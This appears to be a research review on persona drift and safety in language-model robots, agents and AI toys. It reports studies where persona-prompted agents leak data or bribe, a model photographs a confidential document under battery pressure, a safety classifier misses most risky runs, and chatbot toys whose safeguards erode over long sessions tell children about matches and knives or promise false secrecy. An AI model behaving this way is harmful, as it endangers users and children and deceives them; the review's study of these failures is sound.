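Waiting for the score to change before sending a reminder had no consistent advantage over a fixed schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders. A simple timer is therefore good enough until someone develops a better trigger.

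The reminders wore off quickly, perhaps because the software removed each one after a single reply. When the software repeated the whole persona on the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points in stretches with a reminder and fell by 5.2 in stretches without one. The second figure includes the steep early drop, so it exaggerates the contrast. Sending five reminders instead of three helped only a little.

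The model that wrote the specific instructions had access to the scores for the same 18 symptoms that determined the result, so it could target the test directly, an advantage it wouldn't have on a robot. The method also needs several judge models running alongside the conversation. Still, the general idea seems sound and is easy to borrow. For example, "You have stopped making dry remarks" gives Dot more specific guidance than "remember your persona".

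Ding and colleagues tested a simpler method called an anchor. They inserted two short scripted exchanges into the conversation once, one reminding the model that it is an AI assistant without preferences and the other demonstrating a bare command. Scores on personal questions rose almost to the maximum for nearly every model. The anchor practically tells the model how to answer a question about its favourite language, though, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. On other strict formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure that didn't mention identity worked just as well. A robot's anchor would also have to describe the robot's own character, since telling Haru that it has no preferences would remove part of its persona.

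Chat software normally labels each line it gives the model as coming from the user or the assistant. Luo and Laban labelled the lines SELF and PARTNER instead. Human annotators then found no echoing in any pairing, although a judge model still flagged between 3% and 24% of the conversations. The new labels also lowered drift by 0.006 to 0.042 on the embedding measure, with the clearest effect on emotions. These reductions are small, but the change requires no training and hardly any computing. It might also help the two NAO robots in M2HRI keep track of who said what, but Luo and Laban tested only two speakers.

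Lu and colleagues used a form of steering called activation capping, which intervenes only when the model's activity leaves a normal range along the Assistant Axis, and then pushes it back. They report that this reduced harmful and bizarre replies, including in the conversation with the distressed user, without a loss of ability. Holding a model close to the assistant would suit Dot but could make Caleb bland. Caleb's designers would need to work out a normal range from conversations where it is in character, perhaps using persona vectors.

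Leins and colleagues also cite a training method that reduced inconsistency by over 55%. That figure, their own percentages and the results for anchors and capping all come from different tests, so they can't show which method works best. Repeating the persona is the obvious first step for most robot teams because it works with any model.

### When the persona goes missing

A persona can also vanish because of a software fault. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated Paul, a text-based personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the messaging service Discord. Paul had been running automatic "heartbeats", in which the software regularly prompts the agent to check whether anything needs doing. When the user greeted Paul in February 2026, the agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could send messages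 on Discord.

Fraile Navarro found that the software sent the persona only when a session started. On later turns the model received the conversation history without it, and the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478. He had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had gradually weakened the persona, but 46 attempts to reproduce the failure with the persona in place, including an exact replay of the conversation, had all come out normal.

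In a controlled test, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions when the software left out the persona on later turns, and in none of 20 when the software sent it every time. A single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure. When the agent instead came from a conversation with a person that included many details of its persona, it kept treating itself as Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the persona in the system prompt.

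When the user contradicted the agent, normal conversation resumed in only 13 of 37 cases. Even then, the recovery was often superficial. Asked who the user was talking to, 17 of 17 agents that still had the persona answered primarily as Paul, compared with only 1 of 18 that had seemingly recovered. The other 17 answered as Claude. (Fraile Navarro revised the scoring after the coders disagreed, but the original scoring showed almost the same contrast.)

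This is the clearest evidence that a model can revert from an assigned character to its default, although it covers only one model and one family of agent software. Restoring the persona to the system prompt fixed the problem in all ten attempts at the critical turn. Robot designers can check for the same fault by logging the complete text their software sends to the model on every turn.

### What a robot adds

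This kind of fault has many opportunities to occur in a robot. The robot restarts after a flat battery, a crash or an update, and its software may send the model frequent battery and sensor reports, which are similar to heartbeats. If Dot's software restores the conversation after a restart but not the system prompt, Dot could lose its dry humour and any other instructions in that prompt.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models controlling a physical wheeled robot on errands such as delivering butter. Before the researchers told a model that it was a wheeled robot, it would steer the robot down stairs. Afterward it began avoiding stairs, though poor control still sometimes took it over the edge. The few lines of a prompt that describe a robot's body may therefore also protect it from a fall, and a faulty restart could delete them.

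The robot's physical state may also affect its behaviour. Sharrock and colleagues let the battery run low, made the charger appear broken to the model, and offered to fix it in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, but it may not have recognised that the document was confidential, so this is a poor test of whether the low battery changed the model's character. A better test would repeat the request with a full battery and compare both the wording and the decision. The researchers also cleared the conversation before each benchmark task, so the scores (at best 40% for a model, against 95% for people operating the robot) don't measure drift over a day.

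Stored memories can carry drift into the next day. If Dot spends Monday afternoon talking like a generic assistant and the software saves those replies, the model may read them on Tuesday as examples of how Dot talks. Summarising the replies may not help, judging by what happened when coding assistants compressed their sessions. Designers could store what visitors said and leave out the robot's wording, but Dabas and colleagues found that even a note about a user can act like an instruction.

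Speech-recognition errors can make a robot seem to have changed when its persona hasn't. If a woman says her father passed last week and the transcript reads "parked", a cheerful reply about finding a good space will sound callous. The software may also save the mistake as a memory, so the robot asks about the car the following week.

If a robot uses one model to talk and another to plan, its speech and behavior may also stop matching. The conversation model reads everything people have said that day, while the planner may receive only the persona and the latest request. Dot could begin to sound hurried while still driving gently, or a change to the planner's prompt could alter its driving but not its speech. This is a prediction from how such systems work, not a finding. A team could test it by measuring each model's drift separately.

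The model itself can also change when its supplier releases a new version. In ContextEcho, GPT-5.5 drifted more than Claude Opus 4.8. When Ding and colleagues extended the study in September 2026, the order was reversed for the newer versions, with a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. An update could therefore make a robot's character much more or much less stable, even if the prompt stays the same. Where the supplier allows it, designers should stay on a fixed version until they have repeated their tests on the new one.

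### Four weeks with the same robot

Very little evidence comes from people who have met the same language-model robot more than once. In *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students*, Mauliana, Ashok and colleagues (2025) invited 13 students to chat with a physical Ameca robot once a week for four weeks. The robot's persona was a student companion. Its model, a version of Flan-T5-Large, had under a billion parameters and ran locally. After each session, the software stored the conversation and a summary under the student's name. The robot opened the second session by recounting the first.

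On seven-point scales, the students' average rating of the robot's sociability was 4.42 before the first session and 4.40 before the last. Their rating of its agency, or how able it seemed to act and think for itself, went from 5.17 to 5.06. Neither change was significant. But their rating of how alive the robot seemed rose from 3.08 to 4.85. The largest increase came after the second session, when the robot had first recalled an earlier conversation, so its memory may have been the reason. Conversations became shorter in the middle of the study, when the robot replied slowly and had trouble recognizing speech.

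The students didn't tire of the robot, which is encouraging, but their ratings are weak evidence that its personality was stable. A robot can seem equally sociable in two sessions even if its tone changes from dry to gushing. With 13 participants, the study could detect only large changes. The researchers also changed the robot's script between sessions, for example by having it switch topics in the third. Much larger models, with longer prompts and months of memories, might behave quite differently.

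A longer study could also find out why a robot changes. If Dot sounded bland after six weeks, its designers could give the same requests to several copies of its software: one complete, one without the stored memories, one without the current conversation and one with the original version of the model. If the dry humour came back only in the copy without memories, they would know to examine the memories. Before running this test, they should check the log to see whether the persona is still in the prompt, which takes about five minutes.

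## How a persona can change a robot's physical safety

If a restart deletes Dot's persona, visitors get a duller guide. The stakes are higher when a persona also influences how a robot moves, because then even the character its designers intended can hurt someone. A persona can make a robot more willing to comply with requests, or more tolerant of risk. It can lead the robot to claim abilities it lacks, so that people rely on it when they shouldn't. It can also make the robot more careful around some people than around others. (Some people will exploit these weaknesses deliberately, and a character that likes to play along probably makes that easier.)

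### Hot tea and a child on the floor

Pim is a hypothetical home robot with wheels and one arm. Its persona describes it as cheerful, adventurous, devoted to its family and eager to please. Its owner has a video call in two minutes and shouts from her desk, "Bring my tea, quick!" The cleaner's two-year-old son is playing on the floor between the kitchen and the desk. The safe plan is to put a lid on the cup and drive round the sofa, which takes about 20 seconds longer.

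Compliance is the most obvious problem. An eager-to-please model may give the word "quick" more weight than risks nobody mentioned, so Pim leaves the lid off and drives at full speed. The owner would surely have accepted the delay if she had thought about the boy. The danger is greater if the designers define agreeableness as responsiveness to commands, as PEPA's did.

An adventurous persona may lead a robot to take physical risks even when its owner isn't impatient. On a quiet afternoon, an adventurous Pim may squeeze between the boy and the sofa because it will probably get through.

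Before Pim sets off, the cleaner asks whether it can see her son. Pim replies, "Of course, I'll be careful!" This suits the persona, but the tray blocks the camera's view of the floor. If Pim had told her this, she would have picked him up. Stating in the prompt what Pim can and can't do makes such a reply less likely. If the prompt leaves this out, Pim's reply can cause an accident even if the persona doesn't change how it drives.

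Finally, the persona is devoted to the family, which doesn't include the boy. Pim may keep a metre away from the owner's daughter but only half a metre away from the boy. It may also stop at once when its owner shouts but keep going when the cleaner does.

Suppose the designers give the persona only to the model that talks, and a separate planner receives a plain request to deliver tea to the desk urgently.

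| Route to harm | What changes if only the speech module has the persona |
|---|---|
| Willingness to comply | Mostly closes, though the speech module can still accept a bad request and pass it on |
| Tolerance of risk | Closes, though the planner may be careless without any persona |
| Claims to missing abilities | Stays open, because the claims are speech |
| Different treatment of people | Closes for distance and speed, but stays open for whose requests Pim passes on and whom it warns |

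This separation is easy to undermine. The persona still reaches the planner if the speech module sends it a message like "go as fast as you can, she hates waiting". A form with fixed fields for the object, the destination and the urgency would reduce this risk. To prevent false claims, the designers could block Pim from saying that it sees the boy unless the camera software reports a child.

### What a risk-tolerant persona did to software agents

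*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how personas affect harmful actions by software agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases and email. (This is not the team that developed persona vectors.) In one scenario, an agent summarises patient records for a hospital overwhelmed with emergencies. A doctor is waiting for the next summary, and the agent could work faster by using a tool that sends the records to an outside company, though nobody suggests this. As with Pim's tea, the request is harmless, but the situation gives the agent a reason to take an unsafe shortcut.

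They report two rates. The risky action induced rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent took the harmful action under test, either with a tool or in its final message. The risky action considered rate is the share in which it considered that action in its written reasoning, whether or not it took it. GPT-4o judged both. People checked 60 cases and agreed with it 95% of the time on actions taken and 97% on actions considered.

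For the persona test, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 through 400 scenarios with each of eight personas. The personas formed four pairs of opposites, and none was malicious.

| Persona | Took the risky action | Considered it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00% | 23.00% |
| Risk-averse | 17.00% | 20.75% |
| Risk-tolerant | 25.75% | 28.75% |
| Public-first | 17.00% | 19.25% |
| Self-first | 21.75% | 23.75% |
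| Long-term | 17.25% | 20.25% |
| Short-term | 20.00% | 22.75% |
| Meticulous | 19.25% | 22.00% |
| Flexible | 19.50% | 22.50% |

The four personas that Chen and colleagues call safety-friendly (risk-averse, public-first, long-term and meticulous) took the risky action in 17.62% of scenarios on average, compared with 21.75% for their opposites. They considered it in 20.56%, and their opposites in 24.43%. The gap was largest between the risk-averse and risk-tolerant personas, at 8.75 percentage points for actions taken and 8 points for actions considered. The gap in actions taken means that the risk-tolerant agent did something harmful in 103 scenarios and the risk-averse one in 68.

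That gap is probably real. The smaller gaps are less convincing, because changing only the settings that control randomness in the model's output moved the first rate between 18.5% and 20.5%. The meticulous and flexible agents differed by a single scenario. The risk pair accounts for more than half of the difference between the two group averages.

These results seem to conflict with *The Personality Illusion*, where personas barely changed what models did. The persona's wording and placement may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues told the risk-tolerant agent to act swiftly when the potential rewards outweigh "predictable safety", which is close to telling it to take the risky option. They also put the persona in both the system prompt and the user's message. A designer who only describes a robot as "adventurous" might get a much weaker effect, or none.

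The rates don't predict robot accidents, because the agents had no bodies and the harmful actions were things like deception, leaking data, bribery and encouraging violence. Chen and colleagues also built a temptation into every scenario. When they ran 21 models on the full set of 1,396 scenarios, a fifth of the scenarios produced 63% of the risky actions and 41% produced none in any model, so a different selection would have given very different rates. A harmless-sounding description can shift a model's choices even when nobody has asked for anything dangerous, and that effect could carry over to robots.

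Robot makers who test safety by asking questions may underestimate the risk. When Chen and colleagues described a risky action and asked GPT-4.1 whether it was ethical, the model approved it in 3.25% of cases. It picked the risky action in 13.5% of cases when it had to choose between that and a safe one, and took the risky action in 20% when it acted as an agent with tools. Pim's model might likewise answer that nobody should carry open tea past a toddler, and still plan to do it.

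### Training a model to play a role

The personas in *The Shadow Self* were prompts, which designers can delete. Role-play training instead changes the model's weights and can weaken the safety behaviour it learned in earlier training. To play a reckless or spiteful character well, a model has to produce replies that that training discouraged. It may then produce them outside the role too.

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests how far such damage can spread. Jan Betley's team fine-tuned a model on computer code with security flaws, and the model then also gave harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. A personality dataset is narrow too, so a few thousand examples of a robot being careless for comic effect might make the model careless in other situations. But insecure code is harmful in itself, while most robot characters are friendly, so training a cheerful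 guide may do much less damage.

Krabbe and Shi's comparison of prompting and fine-tuning measured how well the models expressed a personality type, so its results don't show whether fine-tuning made the models easier to persuade to do something dangerous. A team that fine-tunes a model to have a persona should run the same safety tests before and after, even if the persona is nice.

### Who gets trusted and which commands get approved

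In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested language models on robot tasks, without a physical robot. The tests covered two of the four routes, unequal treatment and compliance. A revised version of the paper came out in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025.

For the discrimination tests, they gave the models unfinished sentences and compared the probabilities of the possible endings. Some robot planners choose actions this way:

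l* = argmax p(l | i), over the available options l

The researchers tested text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, and Mistral 7B, a small open model. One test sentence had the robot predict whether a person would prefer it to stand close, at a moderate distance or far away. The researchers inserted words for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age, and left everything else the same.

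Autistic people were the only group that GPT-3.5 predicted would want the robot far away. Mistral predicted this for Jewish people and atheists. When asked which facial expression the robot should show, Mistral chose disgust for people described as Iraqi, Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

The results for trust are more directly relevant to physical safety. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as blind, paralysed, "mute" or "gypsy" (a word that many Romani people consider a slur). Azeem and colleagues based this task on earlier work in which a factory robot decides how much weight to give a person's commands based on its trust in them. A robot built this way could give less weight to "stop" from a blind colleague than from a sighted one.

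In the rescue task, the bias mostly went the other way. GPT-3.5 gave low priority to groups including people described as white, able-bodied or cisgender. Azeem and colleagues see this as mostly positive because it reflects which groups are more vulnerable in disasters. But a person's group is a poor reason not to rescue them, since a white man with a broken leg needs help as much as anyone.

Both models are old, and the sentences forced them to answer based on little more than a label. Still, a home robot with memory may well store that a visitor is blind, and the software may include this in a later request. The study doesn't isolate the effect of a persona, because each task came with one fixed role, such as a security patrol officer or a household cleaning robot. To test whether a suspicious guard rates more people as dangerous than a friendly one, researchers would have to change the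 guard's character and keep the question the same.

For the compliance tests, Azeem and colleagues wrote 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids, and mixed in ordinary ones such as making coffee. They told the model that it controlled a robot with arms, and asked it to rate how feasible each task was. In one version, they also asked it to rate whether the task was acceptable. A model failed if it rated even one harmful task as acceptable or feasible. They compare this to aircraft testing, where a single critical failure is reason to ground the plane.

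King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that every model tested failed. The models overwhelmingly approved of a robot taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane from its user, and several rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife.

The pass mark is very strict. A model fails if it calls the knife task feasible but unacceptable, even though that answer is arguably correct, since a robot with an arm can wave a knife. The approvals for removing mobility aids are more worrying, because someone who just wants a clear hallway might ask a robot to do that. The prompt again included no persona, so the test can't show whether an eager-to-please robot would approve more of these tasks than a blunt one.

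### Plans that work and are still dangerous

Pim's owner asked for nothing harmful, so a test of harmful commands would miss the problem with her tea. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks in which an ordinary request can lead to a dangerous plan. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can complete the task by leaving the knife on the table, but the safe plan is to put it in a drawer.

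The model reads a formal description of the task, including facts such as a child being near the table, and returns a list of actions. A program then keeps a danger count d:

d_i = d_{i−1} + δ, if action i meets its danger condition

d_i = d_{i−1}, otherwise

The amount δ depends on the action, and d starts at 0. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and d is still 0 at the end. For Pim, the danger condition could be driving past a child while carrying an open cup. The model's input includes where the child is and whether the cup has a lid, but not the danger condition, so the model has to infer the risk.

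Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, failing to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of them, but between 28% and 29% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the safest, though nearly one in five of its workable plans were dangerous, compared with about half for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They also measured how often a model avoided danger regardless of whether its plan would work, which they call safety intention. The share of plans that were both workable and safe was close to the product of the two abilities:

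safe plans ≈ workable plans × safety intention

For GPT-5, this gives 99.5% × 81.4%, or about 81%. Larger open models produced far more workable plans than small ones, but their safety intention was only slightly higher. The share of workable plans rose from 0.5% for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to 52.5% for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, while safety intention rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. So a robot maker who switches to a larger model may get a robot that completes more tasks but is not much better at noticing the child.

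Models did worse on safety when the safe plan took more extra steps. This is relevant to an eager robot, which might skip steps like putting on a lid or driving round the sofa in order to be quick. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the persona, so whether a persona makes a model skip more of these steps is a guess.

The failure rates would probably be lower on everyday tasks, because the researchers chose this subset for its difficulty. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the tasks were written descriptions that stated every relevant fact, with no robot involved, whereas Pim would first have to notice the boy. A robot in a real living room would also have many irrelevant actions to choose from. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini still produced workable plans almost every time, but its safety rate fell by 22.9 points.

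### Defences and what they miss

Keeping the persona out of the planner is easy and removes one source of risk, but these results suggest that a planner without a persona can be dangerous too. Also, a robot that talks nervously and drives boldly won't seem like one character. A reasonable compromise is to let the persona influence the planner within limits that it can't change. Pim could drive below the speed limit if its character is cautious, but never above it, however adventurous its character is.

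A plan checker examines the planner's actions before the robot carries them out. DESPITE's program shows how to do this with fixed rules, which give the same result for the same plan whatever the robot's persona. But the checker only catches dangers that somebody has written down, and only if the robot's sensors supply the right facts. For example, if the camera misses a boy, the checker will approve a plan that endangers him.

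Using another language model as the checker avoids having to list every danger, but Chen and colleagues got poor results with one. They gave the records of GPT-4.1's 400 runs to Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It flagged six runs, only one of which was among the 80 that GPT-4o had judged risky. A checker built for robots could do much better, but its makers should have to demonstrate that.

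Written safety rules in the prompt are the easiest defence to add. When Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour, its rate of risky actions fell from 20% to 17%. The instruction prevented risky actions in about 8% of the scenarios but led to new ones in another 5%. A specific rule, such as never carrying an open hot drink within a metre of a child, might work better than this general one. But the persona or the owner's request could still override it, and a software fault could drop it from the prompt, as happened to Paul's persona.

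Speed and force limits in the low-level controller don't depend on the model's judgment. The distance a robot needs to stop is roughly:

distance = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is its speed, t is the time it takes to react and a is how hard it brakes. Suppose Pim reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, to avoid spilling the tea. It needs 1 metre to stop from 1 metre per second, but only about 20 centimetres from 0.3 metres per second. If the controller enforces the lower speed whenever someone is close, Pim can still stop in time, however eager its persona is.

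These limits protect people from the robot's movement, but not from what it is carrying. Pim could drive up to the boy gently and hand him the hot tea. An abrupt stop might also spill it on him. So the controller needs information about the task, such as the fact that the cup is hot, and this usually has to come from the parts of the system that make mistakes. Such a limit, like a hard stop on a robot's battery, also works only if somebody has anticipated the danger.

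### What the standards cover

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots, a category that includes mobile servant robots like Pim. Under its 2014 edition, manufacturers identify hazards, reduce them through design and protective measures, and warn users about the remaining risks. That approach works well for collisions and trapped fingers. But the edition was published years before language-model robots, when there was no reason to consider a robot that cheerfully assures a mother it can see her son.

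The EU's Machinery Regulation deals more directly with machines whose behaviour changes. Besides the rules on remote stopping and outside assessment, it bars a control system with self-evolving behaviour from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This would help if Pim began moving into the street, but it helps less with the tea, because bringing drinks across the living room is Pim's job.

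King's College London reports that the researchers want independent safety certification like that for aircraft or medicines, and warn against letting a language model be the only system controlling a physical robot. The warning seems right on the evidence so far. Certification is harder to apply to a persona, because an owner or a software update can change it in a minute, and nobody will recertify a robot after every small change in its personality. Manufacturers could avoid the need for recertification by showing that no persona can alter the safety functions. Otherwise, they should at least repeat the safety tests with the most reckless and the most obliging characters that the product allows.

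### An experiment that changes only the persona

Of the three studies, only *The Shadow Self* varied the persona, and it didn't involve a robot, while the other two used robot tasks. PEPA's low-battery test comes closer to testing how a persona affects a robot's physical safety, but it can't show which trips were unsafe.

A better experiment would use the same robot, model, memories and requests, and change only the character description. It could compare an eager, a blunt, a risk-tolerant and a cautious persona with no persona at all. It should also include a neutral text of the same length, in case any extra paragraph makes the planner less careful. Each persona should run once in the speech module alone and once in both the speech module and the planner, to show how much keeping the persona out of the planner helps.

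The planning half would take little work, because DESPITE already supplies the tasks and the program that scores them. Researchers would need roughly 1,100 tasks per persona for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 25% unsafe plans at the usual 5% significance level, or fewer if every persona gets the same tasks. They should report workable plans and safety intention separately. A timid persona might look safe only because it does nothing. An eager one might finish more tasks but be less careful, and the two effects could cancel out in the overall safety rate.

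Plans don't show how a robot moves, so the researchers should then run a sample of them on a physical robot, with a child-sized dummy on the floor and coloured water in the cup. They could record the robot's speed and distance from the dummy at the closest point, any contact, and how much water it spilled. They should also count how often the low-level controller intervened. If the controller slows the robot to 0.3 metres per second near the dummy, every persona will look equally safe, even if one led to commands for a higher speed on every trip.

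## What a robot character does to the people who live with it

How fond an owner becomes of her robot, what she tells it and how readily she believes it depend largely on the robot's character. A speed limit in the low-level controller keeps the robot from knocking her over, but it has no influence on these.

Suppose Pim, the invented home robot, asks its owner about her day every evening. It remembers that her sister is ill, and it always teases the owner in the same gentle way. Because Pim is predictable, she can confide in it without fearing an awkward reaction. Pim stores each confidence, which makes the next conversation more personal and gives her a reason to confide more. After three months, she says goodnight to Pim, and it has a record of things her sister doesn't know.

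### From liking to trust

How much people like a robot's character affects what they think of the machine. As earlier sections described, people trusted Ameca more when it had a tailored persona, and felt safer with NICO when it was agreeable than when it was rude. Neither study lasted long enough for anyone to become attached.

This kind of trust is misplaced when the robot's character is unrelated to the ability in question. Pim shows an interest in her family, but that is no evidence that it will remind her to take her heart tablets.

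Sun and Wu (2025), in *Systematizing LLM Persona Design*, count attachment and dependence among the main risks of on-screen romantic companions. The safeguards they list include software that detects flattery, reminders that the companion is artificial, and prompts to spend time with other people. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, argues that a toy that is always available and agreeable can make real relationships seem difficult by comparison. This is plausible, since friends are sometimes busy or cross, but the argument is based on how the toys work, not on measured effects on their owners.

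### What a body adds to a chatbot

A robot and a screen can present the same character, so researchers can compare the two. In an experiment published in 2011, Wilma Bainbridge's team had people move books at the request of a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People greeted and cooperated with the robot in both cases. But when it was in the room, they were more likely to comply with its request to put books in the bin, and they left it more personal space.

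In a longer comparison published in 2008, Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal had 45 people who wanted to lose weight keep records at home with a small talking robot, a computer running similar software, or a paper log. On average, people continued for about 51 days with the robot, 36 with the computer and 27 with paper. Neither robot used a language model, and a modern chatbot on a phone would be a stronger alternative than a desktop computer was in 2008. Still, physical presence seems to make people more willing to keep using a machine and do what it suggests. That influence can benefit people, for example if the machine suggests a walk, or harm them if it suggests an expensive subscription.

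Touch may strengthen this effect, but neither experiment isolates it.

A robot also brings microphones and often a camera into the room, where they pick up visitors as well as the owner. Telling the model in its prompt not to ask for private details doesn't switch them off. R.J. Cross of the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, said in KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that what a child says to an AI toy typically goes to several companies, which may store it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of such toys as unacceptable, partly because of privacy.

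Phones are more constantly available than most robots. People take their phones to work, while a large humanoid stays at home and needs charging. The exception is a small toy robot, which a child can take to bed with no adult listening.

### Children's opinions of a robot with feelings

Children are still working out what a robot is, so a claim about its mind may affect them more than it would an adult. *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies with 287 children aged six to nine. Each child saw pictures of NAO robots that differed only in colour. The experimenter said that the "Mind" robot could understand, remember and make choices. The "Heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving and knew what was nice and what was mean. The "Body" robot could feel hunger, pain and tiredness, and a control robot could do none of these things.

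The children rated the robots from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). The table shows the averages from the second study, which was the most careful. The 96 children in that study also heard what each robot could *not* do, and the experimenter checked that they had understood.

| Question | Control | Mind | Heart | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is it to kids like you? | 0.52 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
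| Would you want to be friends with it? | 1.27 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 |
| How nice is it? | 1.56 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 0.99 | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| How smart is it? | 0.79 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 |

Children were more willing to be friends with a robot that had any kind of mind than with the control robot, with effect sizes between 0.47 and 0.70. The effects were larger, between 0.93 and 1.04, in the first study, which didn't spell out what the robots lacked. Children thought the Heart robot was nicer than the Mind robot (an effect size of 0.45) and the Mind robot was smarter (0.61).

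In the third study, pairs of robots gave different names for an unfamiliar object. From the age of about seven and a half, children chose the Mind robot's word over the Heart robot's at least 63% of the time. Other children had to choose which robot's generosity to copy, and they showed no preference. So children liked a robot with feelings more, but they were no more likely to follow it on facts or sharing.

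This is good evidence that a few sentences about a robot's feelings change what a child thinks of it. A toy that says it is sad to see a child go supplies such a sentence itself. But the children only saw pictures, many of them over Zoom, and none of them lived with a robot. The study can't show whether a child would become attached to a robot, tell it secrets, or still want to be friends after it had repeatedly misheard her.

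The youngest participants were six, but companies market some talking toys for three-year-olds. The differences between the Mind, Heart and Body robots mostly emerged between the ages of seven and eight. Younger children may be less able to tell a knowledgeable toy from one that is only nice.

### Talking toys, tested by adults

PIRG tests toys every year before Christmas and added chatbot toys in 2025. Most of the chatbot toys are stuffed animals with a microphone and a speaker, though a few, such as Miko 3, are robots.

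The toy that attracted the most attention in 2025 was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It gave PIRG's testers detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations of more than ten minutes, according to The National (2025). According to PIRG's report, quoted by FlowingData (2025), one toy introduced sexual ideas the testers hadn't mentioned, and two of the four toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

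OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy took Kumma off sale, did a safety audit and resumed sales after about a week. In Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*, Cross said a week seemed fast for such large changes. But when PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

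Suspending one company left similar products on the market. Landymore's *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears* found other bears whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models. One seller advertised "emotional support" and a bear that remembers names and grows with the child.

In 2026, PIRG tested seven toys. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* gives results for six of them.

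| Toy | What PIRG found in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Sexually explicit information, ten places to find knives at home, and how to light a match |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Sexually explicit information and places to find dangerous objects |
| Ebloma ILY Yeti | Mostly avoided mature content, but suggested places to find dangerous objects |
| Ropet Kamomo | Its camera took pictures unexpectedly, even in the mode for minors |
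| FoloToy Kumma | Better than in 2025 |
| Miko 3 | Better than in 2025, and parents can now turn the chatbot off |

Reports differ on how common the problem with dangerous objects was. In Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, a representative of PIRG in Maryland said that all seven toys told testers where to find such objects. Saying that matches are usually in a kitchen drawer is less alarming than explaining how to light one, but a toy shouldn't tell a three-year-old either.

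The panda and the bunny both started out treating the user as a child but stopped doing so as the conversation went on. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. This looks like the persona drift that researchers have measured in text-only systems, except that the toys' safeguards weaken along with their persona. The panda also had a long-term memory and could pick up a conversation a month later. Once its safeguards had weakened, switching it off and on didn't restore them. If an older brother spent an evening trying to make it say something rude, the safeguards could therefore still be weakened when his little sister used it the next day.

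PIRG's testers were adults who pushed the toys with persistent questions, so the results don't show how often a child hears such things. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* describes a Common Sense Media test that came closer to ordinary play. Most of the five toys tested refused direct questions about sex or violence, but some discussed sex in detail or acted out violent scenes during pretend play. That is worrying because young children pretend often. It also suggests that playing a role can lead a toy to break its own rules. Parents who checked the transcripts could have missed these exchanges, since the transcripts often left out words or entire sentences.

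All five toys failed the safety checks. Some claimed to love their users or promised to keep secrets, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers*. A toy that sends a child's words to a company can't honestly promise to keep them secret. The promise fits the character of a best friend, much as Pim's false assurance to the cleaner fitted Pim's character.

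By early December 2026, Amazon had removed most chatbot toys for children from its American site and required brands to get approval before selling new ones. Companions for adults stayed on sale.

### When the toy works as intended

Cross distinguishes toys that break down from toys that work too well as best friends. She considers the first problem fixable, and Kumma's improvement supports her view. The second is harder to fix because companies are often selling companionship.

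In a study published in March 2026, University of Cambridge researchers watched young children and their parents play with Gabbo, a soft toy from the American company Curio. One girl told Gabbo that she loved it, and a boy called it his friend, according to an article reproduced by SoylentNews. Gabbo didn't say "I love you" back. The children became fond of it even though it misjudged whose turn it was to talk and interrupted their play. These observations of individual children don't show whether the affection lasted or did any harm.

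Clinginess, at least, is a choice that designers can reverse. In 2025, Miko 3 suggested another activity when someone switched it off. Cross told KERO that it had stopped doing this by 2026. The change presumably reduces playing time, which is a reason not to rely on companies to make it unprompted.

In a Common Sense Media poll, nearly one in five parents wanted such toys to act as friends or give emotional comfort, which is what worries the researchers. More than half of parents didn't want this.

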